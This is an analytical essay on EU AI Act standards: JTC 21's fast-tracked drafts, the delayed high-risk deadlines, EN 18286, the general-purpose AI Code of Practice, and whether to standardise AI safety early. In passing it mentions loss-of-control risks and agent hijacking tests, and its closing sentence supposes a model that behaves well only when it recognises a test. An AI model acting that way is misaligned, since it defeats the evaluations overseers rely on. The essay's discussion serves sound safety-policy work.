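CEN and CENELEC had already taken unusual steps to speed up the work. *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes measures their technical boards agreed in mid-October 2025 to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The ordinary working groups would then receive these drafts for information and final comments. If the national bodies approved a draft at the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without a final vote.

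The small drafting group puts other participants at a disadvantage. A consumer organisation with one expert on a working group can argue about a clause while the group is writing it, but changing a nearly finished text is much harder, especially under pressure to publish.

Skipping the vote could do more damage, because CEN and CENELEC said that JTC 21 would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. If an expert finds during the enquiry that a robustness test measures the wrong thing, the first edition could still include that test, which may be hard to replace by the time the second edition is ready.

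CEN and CENELEC defended the measures as exceptional and temporary. They had consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers, small firms and environmental groups, and the enquiry remained open to everyone. JTC 21 would start on the next version immediately after publication. The Commission can also refuse to cite a bad standard, so a rushed text does not automatically gain legal force. These are real safeguards, but the Commission was itself pressing for the standards to be finished quickly.

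### The law waits for the standards

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify several digital laws, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported. Under its proposal for the AI Act, the duties for high-risk systems would start once standards and other support were available, and no later than a set date. The legislators chose fixed dates instead. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would otherwise have begun.

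| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The preamble gives late standards as a main reason for the change, along with delays in other guidance and in setting up the national authorities that will enforce the Act. With fixed dates, companies know when to be ready and JTC 21 has a reason to finish. But if the standards are late again, companies will have to interpret phrases like "appropriate level" for themselves, or the legislators will have to postpone the duties a second time.

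The delay also lets more products avoid the new requirements. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the requirements, until it significantly changes the design. Many AI products change so often that they will soon lose this exemption, but the rule gives companies a reason not to improve old systems.

### EN 18286, the first harmonised standard

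The first standard cited in the Official Journal was EN 18286, on quality management. The public enquiry on the draft began on 30 October 2025, according to *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, an analysis by the law firm CMS. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026 and that the Commission cited it on 14 October.

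EN 18286 turns Article 17 into requirements that a company can follow and an auditor can check. Under that article, the supplier of the ranking software needs written procedures for designing the software and controlling changes to it. The supplier must decide what tests to run before, during and after development, and how often to run them. It must also manage its data, monitor the software after sale, report serious incidents to the authorities, keep records and make named people responsible. If it does not fully apply the relevant harmonised standards, it must say how else it will meet the Act's requirements.

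CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* exaggerates when it says the standard "changes everything". As with ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor can check that a company ran the tests it planned, but the standard does not set how accurate the software should be, which Article 15 covers. The company must also include risk management in its quality system, but the detailed requirements come from Article 9 and a separate standard. A company could therefore have a presumption of conformity for the way it works but not for the product it sells.

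EN 18286 is also an awkward fit with the Commission's own checklist, which says that requirements should apply to products. There was little alternative, because Article 17 itself regulates the company. JTC 21 finished this standard first, which is unsurprising because the experts did not need a new way to measure AI.

### Nine areas still without a cited standard

The Commission asked for standards in ten areas. When EN 18286 came out, JTC 21 was still drafting standards for the other areas, including risk management, datasets, robustness and cybersecurity. The table gives the article behind each request and what a general standard could reasonably settle with existing measurements.

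| Area | Article | What a general standard could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | The steps a company must take, but not one acceptable level of risk for every use |
| Datasets | 10 | Records of where data came from, and checks for missing groups; people disagree about limits on bias |
| Logging | 12 | Which events a system must record |
| Information for users | 13 | What the instructions must contain |
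| Human oversight | 14 | Controls such as a way to stop the system; whether people notice its mistakes needs trials with users |
| Accuracy | 15 | How to choose and report a measure; pass marks only for particular uses |
| Robustness | 15 | Tests against defined disturbances, which are most reliable for narrow systems |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | Ordinary computer security; resistance to attacks on the model itself is harder to test |
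| Quality management | 17 | The company's procedures, in EN 18286 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | How assessors should check a system, but not the missing pass marks |

The schedule is tight. EN 18286, the quality management standard, took 349 days from the start of its public enquiry to its citation. A draft that takes equally long must begin its enquiry by 18 December 2026 to be cited by 2 December 2027, the day the first duties apply. If it were cited that day, companies would have no time to adapt their products. Skipping the final vote could save some weeks, but the Commission may need longer to review standards on robustness and cybersecurity, which are harder subjects than quality management.

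Some suppliers will also be able to meet the cybersecurity requirement through the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for products with digital parts. Under the amended AI Act, a high-risk system that meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, but there is no similar alternative for accuracy and robustness.

### A code of practice in place of standards

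The Act's separate duties for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. No harmonised standards for these duties existed then, and those now being written cover only high-risk systems. Independent experts instead drafted a voluntary Code of Practice, with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. The Commission published it in July 2025. Most leading Western developers signed it, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

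That chapter applies to the most capable models. Each company writes a framework describing how it will assess and reduce severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or people losing control of a model. The company also defines and justifies the levels of risk it will accept. The Code requires much more testing and reporting than a general management standard, but the company still sets the limit, as it does under ISO 14971 for medical devices.

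The Code has less legal weight than a harmonised standard. The European Union stated in the Omnibus that codes of practice do not give a presumption of conformity. A company can cite the Code to show how it meets its duties, but an authority does not assume that it has met them. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate.

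Even the parts of the Code about management have needed interpretation. The European Commission's study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) is devoted to one of the Code's commitments. Under it, a company must assign four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The company must give those responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". The study draws on legal analysis and practice in other dangerous industries to produce a checklist for assigning the jobs. Auditors could use such a checklist, but they could easily disagree about whether a company's culture is healthy.

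The Code was a sensible way to fill the gap. Drafting took less than a year, and the Code could record current practice without waiting for a committee to agree on tests. The drawbacks of this faster process are that no national standards bodies voted on the Code and companies can decline to sign it. Its definitions may outlast it, because a committee that eventually writes a standard for these models will probably start with the ones companies already use.

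### Who writes the standards, and who can watch

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about how the Commission oversees JTC 21. It said a few large companies dominated the work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and open the committee's minutes and working documents to the public.

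Outsiders can learn little about the committee's membership. Only participants can see its online platform, which lists the experts and the national bodies that appointed them, but not their employers. When experts use information from a meeting that is not in the official minutes, CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct also forbids them to identify other participants or those participants' employers without permission. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) advised people who wanted access to join through their national standards body.

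The complaint relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In the *James Elliott* case of 2016, the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in 2024 it ruled that there was an overriding public interest in access to them. The Commission answered that a draft has no legal effect before citation, so these rulings do not cover drafts or minutes. It added that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. It also rejected applying its expert groups' strict conflict-of-interest rules to standards work, arguing that they would exclude the companies that make AI systems and know most about them.

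On the balance of interests, the Commission cited a survey that JTC 21's inclusiveness group began in March 2025. According to the Commission, the survey showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. This is weak evidence against the complaint, because the results are on the closed platform and the Commission holds no official figures of its own. A headcount also does not show who has time to write drafts and attend every meeting. Some of the "independent" experts may be consultants with industry clients, a connection the campaigners wanted them to disclose.

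Other groups do have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and ETUC leads the inclusiveness group. The EU helps fund their work, with grants averaging €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC, but this money has to cover standards on every subject, not just AI.

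In April 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, wrote in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the court had not yet decided whether the public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants. Her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But it encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions. She announced this request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

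The Commission is right that companies have to take part, since a test that engineers cannot carry out protects nobody. But the need for their participation does not justify hiding their names. Also, if the public sees only the finished standard, researchers cannot find out which tests the committee rejected or why it chose a particular threshold. NIST avoided this problem with AES by publishing its reasons.

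### Restricting, withdrawing or replacing a standard

After the Commission cites a harmonised standard, a member state or the European Parliament can object that it does not fully satisfy the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it. A restriction removes the presumption of conformity from part of a standard. In 2015, for example, the Commission restricted a standard for earth-moving machines because of doubts about whether its rules gave drivers a good enough view. Manufacturers could still follow the rest of the standard, but they had to show separately that their machines met the law on visibility.

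The same procedure could remove a bad robustness test from an AI standard without cancelling the useful parts. A researcher who finds that systems pass the test and then fail in use would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to start it. Withdrawal would also leave companies without their presumption of conformity until a new standard is ready.

Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission fill such gaps with its own technical rules, called "common specifications". These carry the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. The Commission may adopt them if no suitable standard is likely to be cited within a reasonable time and, for instance, the standards bodies have missed their deadline or their standards do not adequately protect fundamental rights. Companies that do not follow the specifications must justify that their own solution is equally good. Once a harmonised standard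 covers the same requirements, the Commission must repeal the corresponding specifications.

In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to write common specifications for the AI Act, although the standards were already late. It was considering guidance instead, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. This caution makes sense for subjects such as robustness, since Commission officials have no better tests than the experts on JTC 21. For logging or user instructions, where the main task is agreeing on a list, the Commission could write usable rules much sooner.

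## Standardise AI safety now or later: the arguments, and ways to keep a standard open to change

US law forbids hiring practices that produce unjustified gaps between races or sexes, but the statute sets no threshold for the size of the gap. In 1978 four federal agencies issued guidelines for employers who used paper-and-pencil tests. Under their four-fifths rule, a test deserves scrutiny if one group passes it less than 80 per cent as often as the most successful group. If 50 of 100 men pass, at least 40 of 100 women should. According to Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, employers who use AI to choose applicants still work under these guidelines, because neither Congress nor the agencies have written any that fit machine learning.

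Supporters of early AI standards can point out that the guidelines gave employers and courts something definite to apply. Those who would rather wait can reply that a rule of thumb for written tests is still in use after 48 years and now applies to software that works quite differently.

### The case for waiting

The argument for waiting starts from the claim that nobody has shown the proposed criteria work. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) think that an AI standard written today is unlikely to be good enough in a year. In less than a year, ChatGPT gained a new underlying model and the ability to interpret pictures and then to make them. In early 2023, programs such as AutoGPT began using language models to carry out multi-step plans, although people had assumed that a model that only produced text could not act as an agent. An auditor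 working from a 2022 checklist would not have tested for this. ISO takes 18 to 36 months to write a standard.

Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, made a similar argument in 2024 against mandatory rules for high-risk AI. It thought rules based on typical uses would either miss harms nobody yet knew about or cost more than they saved. *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (Yoo, 2026) recounts that the government has since shelved its proposal.

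This premise is true of only some criteria. NIST can already measure how well a program matches faces, and a duty to report serious incidents makes sense whatever a model can do. The argument also holds only if waiting will produce the missing evidence. After American regulators had compared new medical devices with old ones for 35 years, the Institute of Medicine still lacked the data to design a better review process.

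The next premise is that wrong criteria persist, as NIST's password rules did for 13 years. They can also spread to places where they don't fit. One standards expert told Roberts and Ziosi that deploying a system that followed the four-fifths rule would be illegal in the UK. That is probably too sweeping, since calculating a ratio breaks no law. But British equality law contains no 80 per cent margin, so an employer who used the rule to excuse a smaller gap could lose in court. A test for electrical insulation transfers between countries much more easily than a judgement about how much inequality is acceptable.

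### OSI, a standard that its users abandoned

Premature standards do not always last. In 1977 ISO began work on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a set of rules that would let computers from different manufacturers communicate. ISO published the overall model in 1984, and committees then wrote detailed protocols for each of its seven layers, often before anyone had used them on a large network.

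American researchers already had a working alternative called TCP/IP. The ARPANET, the military research network that preceded the internet, switched to it on 1 January 1983. The US government nevertheless backed OSI, and from August 1990 required federal agencies to ask for it when buying new network equipment. Many agencies kept using TCP/IP, which was cheaper and already connected them to other people. The government dropped the requirement in 1995, and TCP/IP now runs the internet. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains it, wants at least two independent, working implementations before it makes a protocol a full Internet Standard.

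OSI shows that even an official requirement can fail to lock in a standard if users have something better and can switch to it. Safety criteria seldom meet those conditions. An agency that bought OSI equipment soon noticed if it could not reach anyone, whereas a company with a poor fairness test may never see the problem, because the harm falls on rejected applicants.

David Clark, one of the internet's designers, said the right time to set a standard is the lull between a burst of research and a burst of investment. Acting in that lull would avoid Collingridge's dilemma of acting too early or too late. But AI research and investment are now both growing quickly, so a lull may not come for a very long time.

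### When a limit becomes a target

Opponents of early standards also fear that companies will comply with a standard instead of using their judgement. Manheim and colleagues warn that a numerical limit pushes companies to get as close to it as they can without exceeding it. Suppose one company's software wrongly rejects 2 per cent of good applicants and another's rejects 7 per cent, an average of 4.5. A standard then sets a limit of 5 per cent. If the worse company improves to 5 and the better one saves money by slipping to 5, the average rises to 5.

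Publishing a test also lets developers distort the result by training their models on the questions. They can distort it even without doing that, for instance by choosing whichever version of a model scores best.

These are good reasons to keep some test questions secret and to require improvement below the limit where practicable. They are weaker reasons for having no standard, because they depend on companies exercising good judgement without one. A standard can also require judgement, as ISO 14971 does by making medical device manufacturers weigh the risks that remain.

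### The case for acting now

Algorithms are already harming people while committees deliberate over standards. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to score childcare benefit claims for fraud risk. The authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and parents from immigrant backgrounds suffered disproportionately. Just Security blames the lack of any published standard for an acceptable error rate or adequate human review, since such a standard might have forced an earlier correction.

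The example supports the argument only in part. Dutch law already prohibited discrimination, and the country's data protection authority later fined the tax authority for using claimants' nationality unlawfully. Officials who ignored the law might also have ignored a standard. Still, an outsider can more easily show that an error rate exceeds a published figure than prove discrimination inside a secret scoring system.

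A second argument for acting now is that without a standard, companies' own practices become the default. If someone sues and no standard defines "appropriate" accuracy, a court may have to judge the company largely by its own documents. Just Security proposes testing any rule by whether a regulator could use it to judge a company against something other than the company's own choices.

The largest developers are now organising their own standards body. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they plan to launch it by early 2027, with standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. The body would be modelled on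 FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA answers to a federal agency, but the AI companies plan to operate without government oversight. They originally wanted oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration.

The companies still have influence when a standard is set early through an official body. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said large technology firms pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Others said big companies place experts on several national committees at once, which helps them because each country has one vote. The official process is still better in one respect, because people outside the industry can vote against a bad criterion.

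The remaining argument is that drafting a standard exposes disagreement and missing knowledge. In 2011, for example, the European Commission recommended counting a material as "nano" if at least half of its particles measured between 1 and 100 nanometres. Laboratories had no reliable routine way to count such small particles in many materials, and the European research project NanoDefine then spent several years developing methods. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) includes this case among four from other fields and concludes that definitions and measurement standards should come early.

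Drafting can also hide disagreement. One ISO/IEC report on bias in AI, for example, treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and does not directly address fairness. That may have made consensus easier, but it leaves open whether a perfectly accurate prediction can be unfair. Canada's proposed AI law failed in 2025 partly because it left nearly all the detail to later regulations, and critics said they could not judge rules that did not yet exist.

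*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) makes a broader case for getting involved "sooner rather than later". Rivals who agree on a definition or a measurement may find it easier to agree on limits later. Governments followed this sequence to protect the ozone layer, adopting a general convention in 1985 and binding limits on particular chemicals two years later. But the convention itself set no limits, so this example is better evidence for agreeing early on vocabulary and measurement than for setting pass marks early.

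### Who should write the detailed tests?

Roberts and Ziosi seek a middle position between the two. They interviewed 50 people who write AI standards, use them or work for rival organisations, and focused on fairness in language models. The interviewees respected the formal bodies' procedures but thought them too slow for new technical problems. One estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable taking part. Wider participation, which most people favour, had slowed the work further, because new members reopened questions that were almost settled.

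Under the proposal, bodies such as ISO would standardise well-understood, "trailing-edge" duties such as assessing risks and keeping records. Newer organisations, such as the industry consortium MLCommons and government AI institutes, would write detailed "leading-edge" specifications for testing models. For example, a formal standard might require a company to test for bias, and an MLCommons benchmark would supply the test. MLCommons already has a formal link with the ISO/IEC committee on AI, but the government institutes' links with the committee seem weak.

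Interviews are a good way to learn how committees work, since little of this is public. But they can't show whether the division would produce better criteria, and the sample was not meant to represent the whole field. The proposal would also move the most important decision, setting a pass mark, to the detailed specification. The organisations that can write such a specification quickly are often those with the fewest participants. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) partly addresses this by recommending the widest participation for subjects that benefit from it, such as shared methods for interpreting what happens inside a model.

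Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent board for AI audits, modelled on the board that sets American accounting rules, which issues guidance whenever companies invent a new kind of transaction. The AI board would combine general principles, such as openness about how a company trained its model, with minimum rules that it could change quickly. Auditors would have to report dangerous faults even if the company fixed them before release. The proposal leaves open who would pay for the board and appoint its members. Those choices matter because Manheim and colleagues want companies to take part but not to control the result.

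Yoo prefers voluntary standards, with performance requirements that differ by industry. Keeping them out of the law makes them easier to revise, and customers can choose between competing versions. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) calls this a "second-best" answer, to be compared with regulation as it works in practice, which also has faults. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that detailed specifications give clear guidance but go out of date faster. The approach works best when the buyer suffers from a bad product. Yoo argues that no company wants to deploy a system that performs badly, but an employer may be content with software that saves time even if it unfairly rejects applicants.

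### How long a mistake lasts

A simple model shows what much of the disagreement depends on. Let *p* be the chance that a criterion adopted now is wrong. If it is right, it brings a benefit *b* each year for the *T* years before people would otherwise have adopted a well-tested one. If it is wrong, it does harm worth *c* each year, compared with having no standard, for the *L* years until someone corrects it. Acting now is better on average if

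(1 − *p*) *b* *T* > *p* *c* *L*.

Suppose the criterion has an even chance of being wrong, *b* is 10, *c* is 4, and acting now gains three years. The left side is 0.5 × 10 × 3 = 15. If a mistake takes eight years to correct, the right side is 0.5 × 4 × 8 = 16, so it is better to wait. With a correction time of three years, the right side falls to 6 and it is better to act now. The two sides are equal when correction takes 7.5 years.

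These numbers are invented, but they show why it is worth making standards easier to correct. If correcting a mistake takes eight years, a criterion needs about a 52 per cent chance of being right to justify acting now. Cutting that time to three years lowers the threshold to about 29 per cent.

The model leaves out the cost of correcting a criterion, when companies must retrain staff and replace equipment. If that cost is 20, the right-hand side for a three-year delay becomes 0.5 × (12 + 20) = 16, and waiting is better again. The model also leaves out criteria that are partly right, and the ways its quantities affect one another. A criterion that everyone adopts brings a bigger benefit if it is right, but it is also harder to remove if it is wrong. Using it may reveal its faults, as attacks revealed faults in DES, so acting now can shorten the wait for a better one.

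The benefit and the harm also depend on what would happen otherwise. Yoo follows the Productivity Commission in arguing that regulators should compare a self-driving car with a competent human driver, not with a world without accidents. By the same reasoning, the alternative to an official standard is usually a company's own practice, which may also be wrong and last for years. An average is a poor guide if a mistake could be catastrophic, because correcting the standard afterwards can't undo a disaster.

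### Ways to correct a standard sooner

Standards bodies and regulators can limit the damage from a wrong criterion in several ways. The table suggests an AI subject that suits each.

| Method | What it changes in the model | A suitable AI subject |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Limits *L* | Methods for red-teaming |
| Scheduled review | Shortens *L* if reviewers have evidence and can act on it | Accuracy limits for a particular use |
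| Provisional specification | Shortens *L* by discouraging people from relying on the text | Tests of how often a model refuses harmful requests |
| Stable duty with a replaceable test | Shortens *L* and lowers the cost of correction | Resistance to attacks on a model |
| Safety margin | Reduces *c* for mistakes that the margin covers | Levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards |

An expiry date is the simplest way to keep a standard open to change. In the example above, a six-year limit, like the one on Publicly Available Specifications, brings the expected harm down to 12, which is below the expected benefit of 15. But if nothing is ready to replace the old text when it expires, a committee may renew it to avoid leaving a gap. It would help to let the text lapse unless someone produces new evidence that the criterion works.

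Reviews often run late or change nothing. The Commission was due to review its nanomaterial definition by December 2014, but it didn't issue a revised version until June 2022, and that version kept the 50 per cent threshold. The DES cipher was likewise repeatedly renewed after review.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on chemicals that destroy ozone, has a better review procedure. Experts must assess the science at least every four years, and governments can then tighten the limits on chemicals already covered without negotiating a new treaty. The original agreement would have halved the use of the main chemicals. In 1990 governments decided to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved their deadline forward to 1996. The reviewers had good measurements of the ozone layer to work from. An AI standard could copy part of this procedure by stating in advance what evidence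 would lead to a change, such as a given number of systems that pass a test and then fail in use.

Provisional documents warn readers that a criterion may change. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes guidelines of this kind for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. It describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right but had used methods that made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues want researchers to revise shared guidelines continually as results come in, and say that nobody should rely on an audit system before people have tested it in practice. But buyers may ignore the warning, because a contract can cite a provisional text as easily as a permanent one. Roberts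 and Ziosi add that faster procedures get less scrutiny, which makes it easier for companies to shape the result.

If a standard keeps its lasting duties separate from the tests used to check them, the tests can be replaced without reopening the whole standard. For example, the standard could permanently require companies to check whether outsiders can hijack an AI agent, while a separate document lists the attacks to test for this year. Cryptographic agility and the FDA's change plans use a similar idea.

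Yoo describes a standard for automated driving that lists 23 attributes an assessor can verify by inspection and six that only real-world use can demonstrate. A regulator could enforce requirements of the first kind immediately and treat the second kind as provisional until there is enough evidence from the road.

If a law cites one edition of a test, that edition stays in force even after a newer one is published, as with the FDA's rule citing ISO 13485. If the law cites whatever edition is current, the private body that writes the test can change people's legal duties without the legislature's approval. A regulator could instead approve each new edition through a short public procedure, perhaps with a deadline of a few months.

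### Safety margins and the boiler code

Engineers have long used safety margins to cope with what they do not know. Boiler explosions were common in the United States in the early twentieth century, and one in 1905 killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) completed its first boiler code in 1914, when engineers could not reliably find hidden flaws in steel or calculate every stress.

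The code dealt with this by dividing the steel's strength by a design factor of 5. For a simple cylinder of radius *r* that holds pressure *P*, made of steel with tensile strength *U*, the wall thickness *t* has to satisfy

*t* ≥ *F* *P* *r* / *U*,

where *F* is the design factor. With a radius of half a metre, a pressure of 2 megapascals and a strength of 400 megapascals, a factor of 5 requires a wall 12.5 millimetres thick.

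ASME allowed a safety factor of 4 during the Second World War to save steel, and later made the change permanent. In 1999 it reduced the factor to 3.5, after decades of improvement in materials, welding and inspection. The same cylinder then needed a wall 8.75 millimetres thick, which used 30 per cent less steel than in 1914. Under alternative rules for pressure vessels, makers may use an even lower factor if they do more thorough analysis and inspection. This gives companies a reason to pay for better knowledge, because it lets them use less material.

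A shortage, rather than a discovery, prompted the first reduction, so economic pressure can also shrink a margin before the evidence supports it. But ASME started with a cautious margin and could watch how vessels performed after each change. Starting with thin walls and making every owner replace them later would have been much harder.

A regulator could apply the same idea to AI. Suppose it wants extra safeguards for any model that can complete 40-hour software tasks, but tests may understate the length of task a model can complete by a factor of 2.3. It could require the safeguards at a measured 17 hours and raise that threshold as the measurements improve. Companies would sometimes pay for safeguards they did not need, which would give them a reason to help make the test more accurate. Such a margin protects against imprecise measurement of the right property, but it may not help at all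 if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, or if the danger has little to do with task length.
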